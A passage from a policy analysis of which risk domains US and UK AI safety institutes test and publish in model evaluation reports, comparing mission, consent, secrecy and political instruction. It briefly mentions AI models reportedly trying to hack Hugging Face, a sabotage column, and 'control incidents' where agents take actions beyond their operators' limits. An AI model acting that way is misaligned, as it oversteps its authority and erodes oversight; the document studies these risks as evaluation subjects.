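The two joint reports of 2024 also cover two institutes with different missions, US AISI and UK AISI, each running its own tests on the same model in the same domains. The clearest difference was that US AISI published its biology scores and UK AISI withheld them. Both institutes had chosen biology, so that difference comes from their publication policies.

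Across the three comparisons, an institute's mission explains its coverage of a few domains well, mainly censorship and adoption in the American reports. It explains omissions poorly, because a subject can stay in an institute's mission for years without appearing in its reports, as biology has at CAISI.

### Consent, timing and secrecy

Developers' consent explains the choice of models better than the choice of domains. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, and it has published mostly on those. UK AISI needs cooperation to test an unreleased American model. But CAISI's coverage of open-weight models ranges from three columns for V4 Pro to seven for the earlier DeepSeek models, and it should be fairly steady if consent also determined the domains.

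Testing a model before or after its release has at most a small effect on how broad the report is. Testers have more time with a model that is already public, so reports on released models should be broader. The eight reports in the table whose tests clearly took place after release cover an average of 3.5 columns, compared with 2.5 for the four whose tests clearly took place before. Leaving out the unusually broad 2025 DeepSeek report halves this gap, and with so few reports, the rest could easily be chance. CAISI also published narrow reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, even though it could have kept testing both models.

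Secrecy best explains the pattern in the biology column. UK AISI's only biological and chemical capability results in the table come from its two pooled reports, which don't name the models. US AISI's scores for named models came from a public benchmark. The table has no biology capability results after December 2025.

Concern about helping attackers can't explain most of the other gaps. CAISI published hijacking results in September 2025, left them out of its next two reports, and published them again in more detail in July 2026. It would not have done so if the figures had been too sensitive to release.

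### Ready-made tests and the rise in cyber threats

Institutes tend to test subjects for which they already have a convenient method. UK AISI and CAISI both rely heavily on automated tests, which software can run on one model after another. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from CAISI, asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to such tests. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that the international network of institutes has also agreed on practices for them. Automated testing works well for hacking challenges but not for studies of how much a model helps people. UK AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same cyber tests it had given GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro as soon as Kimi K3's weights were public.

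Convenience explains why some subjects are rare, but not why an institute would stop using a test it already has. CAISI inherited a biology benchmark from US AISI and had a hijacking test by early 2025 and a censorship test by that September, but it left each of them out of at least two later reports. An institute that lacks a test can also sometimes write one quickly. UK AISI wrote its test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks and published results about two months after the July 2026 incident that prompted it.

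The growth of AI hacking in 2026 partly explains the prominence of cyber in these evaluations. The threat was visible in the week of the Kimi K3 report, when The Decoder wrote that OpenAI models had tried to hack into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which fended them off with considerable effort.

Yet cyber did not become more common in the reports. It has a C in six of the seven reports published before April 2026, and in six of the nine published since. What changed is that the other domains fell away:

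| | Before April 2026 | April 2026 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the table | 7 | 9 |
| Reports with a cyber capability result | 6 | 6 |
| Reports with a biology or chemistry capability result | 4 | 0 |
| Average number of columns with results | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Both institutes already considered cyber important in 2024, so recent events can't be the reason they chose it. The events may instead have led them to publish quickly on one subject rather than wait for results on several. This explanation fits UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and the joint report on Kimi K3. It fits CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 less well, because that report covers three subjects CAISI had previously dropped. It also doesn't explain why the V4 Pro report covers the cost of solving mathematics problems but not jailbreaks.

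Events more clearly determined the subject of the British reports of September and October 2026, which both test for behavior that UK AISI had just seen in its own laboratory.

### Censorship as a sign of political instruction

Censorship is the only domain where a political instruction explains the choice much better than the alternatives. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included an instruction for CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and in September CAISI published a score for this. Neither institute's earlier reports include anything similar. Convenience does not explain the choice, because CAISI had no ready-made test and had to write one. The models were publicly downloadable, so consent and deadlines played no part. No sudden incident had drawn attention to the subject.

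The form of the test is further evidence. CAISI's score measures agreement with "talking points", the plan's term, and ignores refusals, even though they are an obvious sign of censorship.

The evidence is not proof, because CAISI might have tested for censorship without the plan. Lutnick's tasks of June 2025 already included a search for "malign foreign influence", and Chinese law gives any evaluator a reason to look for censorship. The plan is still the best explanation for the date and the wording, and perhaps for CAISI's decision to publish the results prominently.

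The censorship column is empty after December 2025, although CAISI's later reports are also about Chinese models. That instruction stayed the same throughout, so something else must explain the change.

An instruction can therefore lead an institute to take up a subject and build a test for it, but it doesn't determine what the institute publishes. Biosecurity, for example, has been among CAISI's tasks from the start, yet CAISI has published no test of biological capability. A dash in the table is thus weak evidence that a subject lies outside an institute's mission.

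### What CAISI's guidance covers

CAISI also publishes guidance for developers and evaluators. If its evaluation reports reflected its view of the risks, they should cover roughly the same subjects as the guidance.

At the start of 2025, US AISI's guidance and testing covered fairly similar risk domains. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft that US AISI issued that January, has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. US AISI had expanded its advice on these domains in a revision that drew on comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST. In its two reports from the previous months, US AISI had tested biological and cyber capabilities, but not chemical ones.

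Later guidance deals more with methods than with domains. NIST lists documents on automated benchmarks, the statistics of evaluations, and monitoring AI after deployment. These can improve the tests in any column of the table, so they are weak evidence of which risks CAISI considers most important.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, is more specific. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it doesn't cover hijacking, which CAISI has tested. It does cover the kind of behavior in the table's sabotage column,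 where CAISI has no results.

A second problem for the mission explanation is that CAISI helped write detailed advice on agents acting on their own, which Lutnick's six tasks don't mention. An institute that tested only what its mission named would have had no reason to help write it. The advice also includes notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly, so CAISI evidently doesn't regard the whole subject as too sensitive to discuss.

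NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest guidance, a draft guide on uplift (NIST SP 2400-801), on November 24, with comments due by February 22, 2027. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.) The draft came out after every report in the table, so it can't have influenced their choice of domains and can only show which kinds of evidence CAISI now wants evaluators to produce.

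The title names a method of testing, and uplift can concern harmful or ordinary work. The January 2025 draft was about misuse, the risk that a model might help someone carry out an attack. In March 2026, however, NIST wrote about measuring "workforce or productivity uplift", which is a benefit. Both uses fit CAISI's mission, which includes national security and the adoption of American technology. A guide to uplift could therefore support biosecurity tests, studies of office work or both.

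CAISI's published model reports contain no uplift study in any domain, including whichever domains SP 2400-801 covers. CAISI tests models without human users, measuring benchmark scores, refusals and resistance to attack. The only uplift result in the table comes from UK AISI's study of novices who planned how to recover a virus. CAISI's benchmark scores can show that one model outperforms another at hacking or software engineering, but not how much either model would improve a person's performance.
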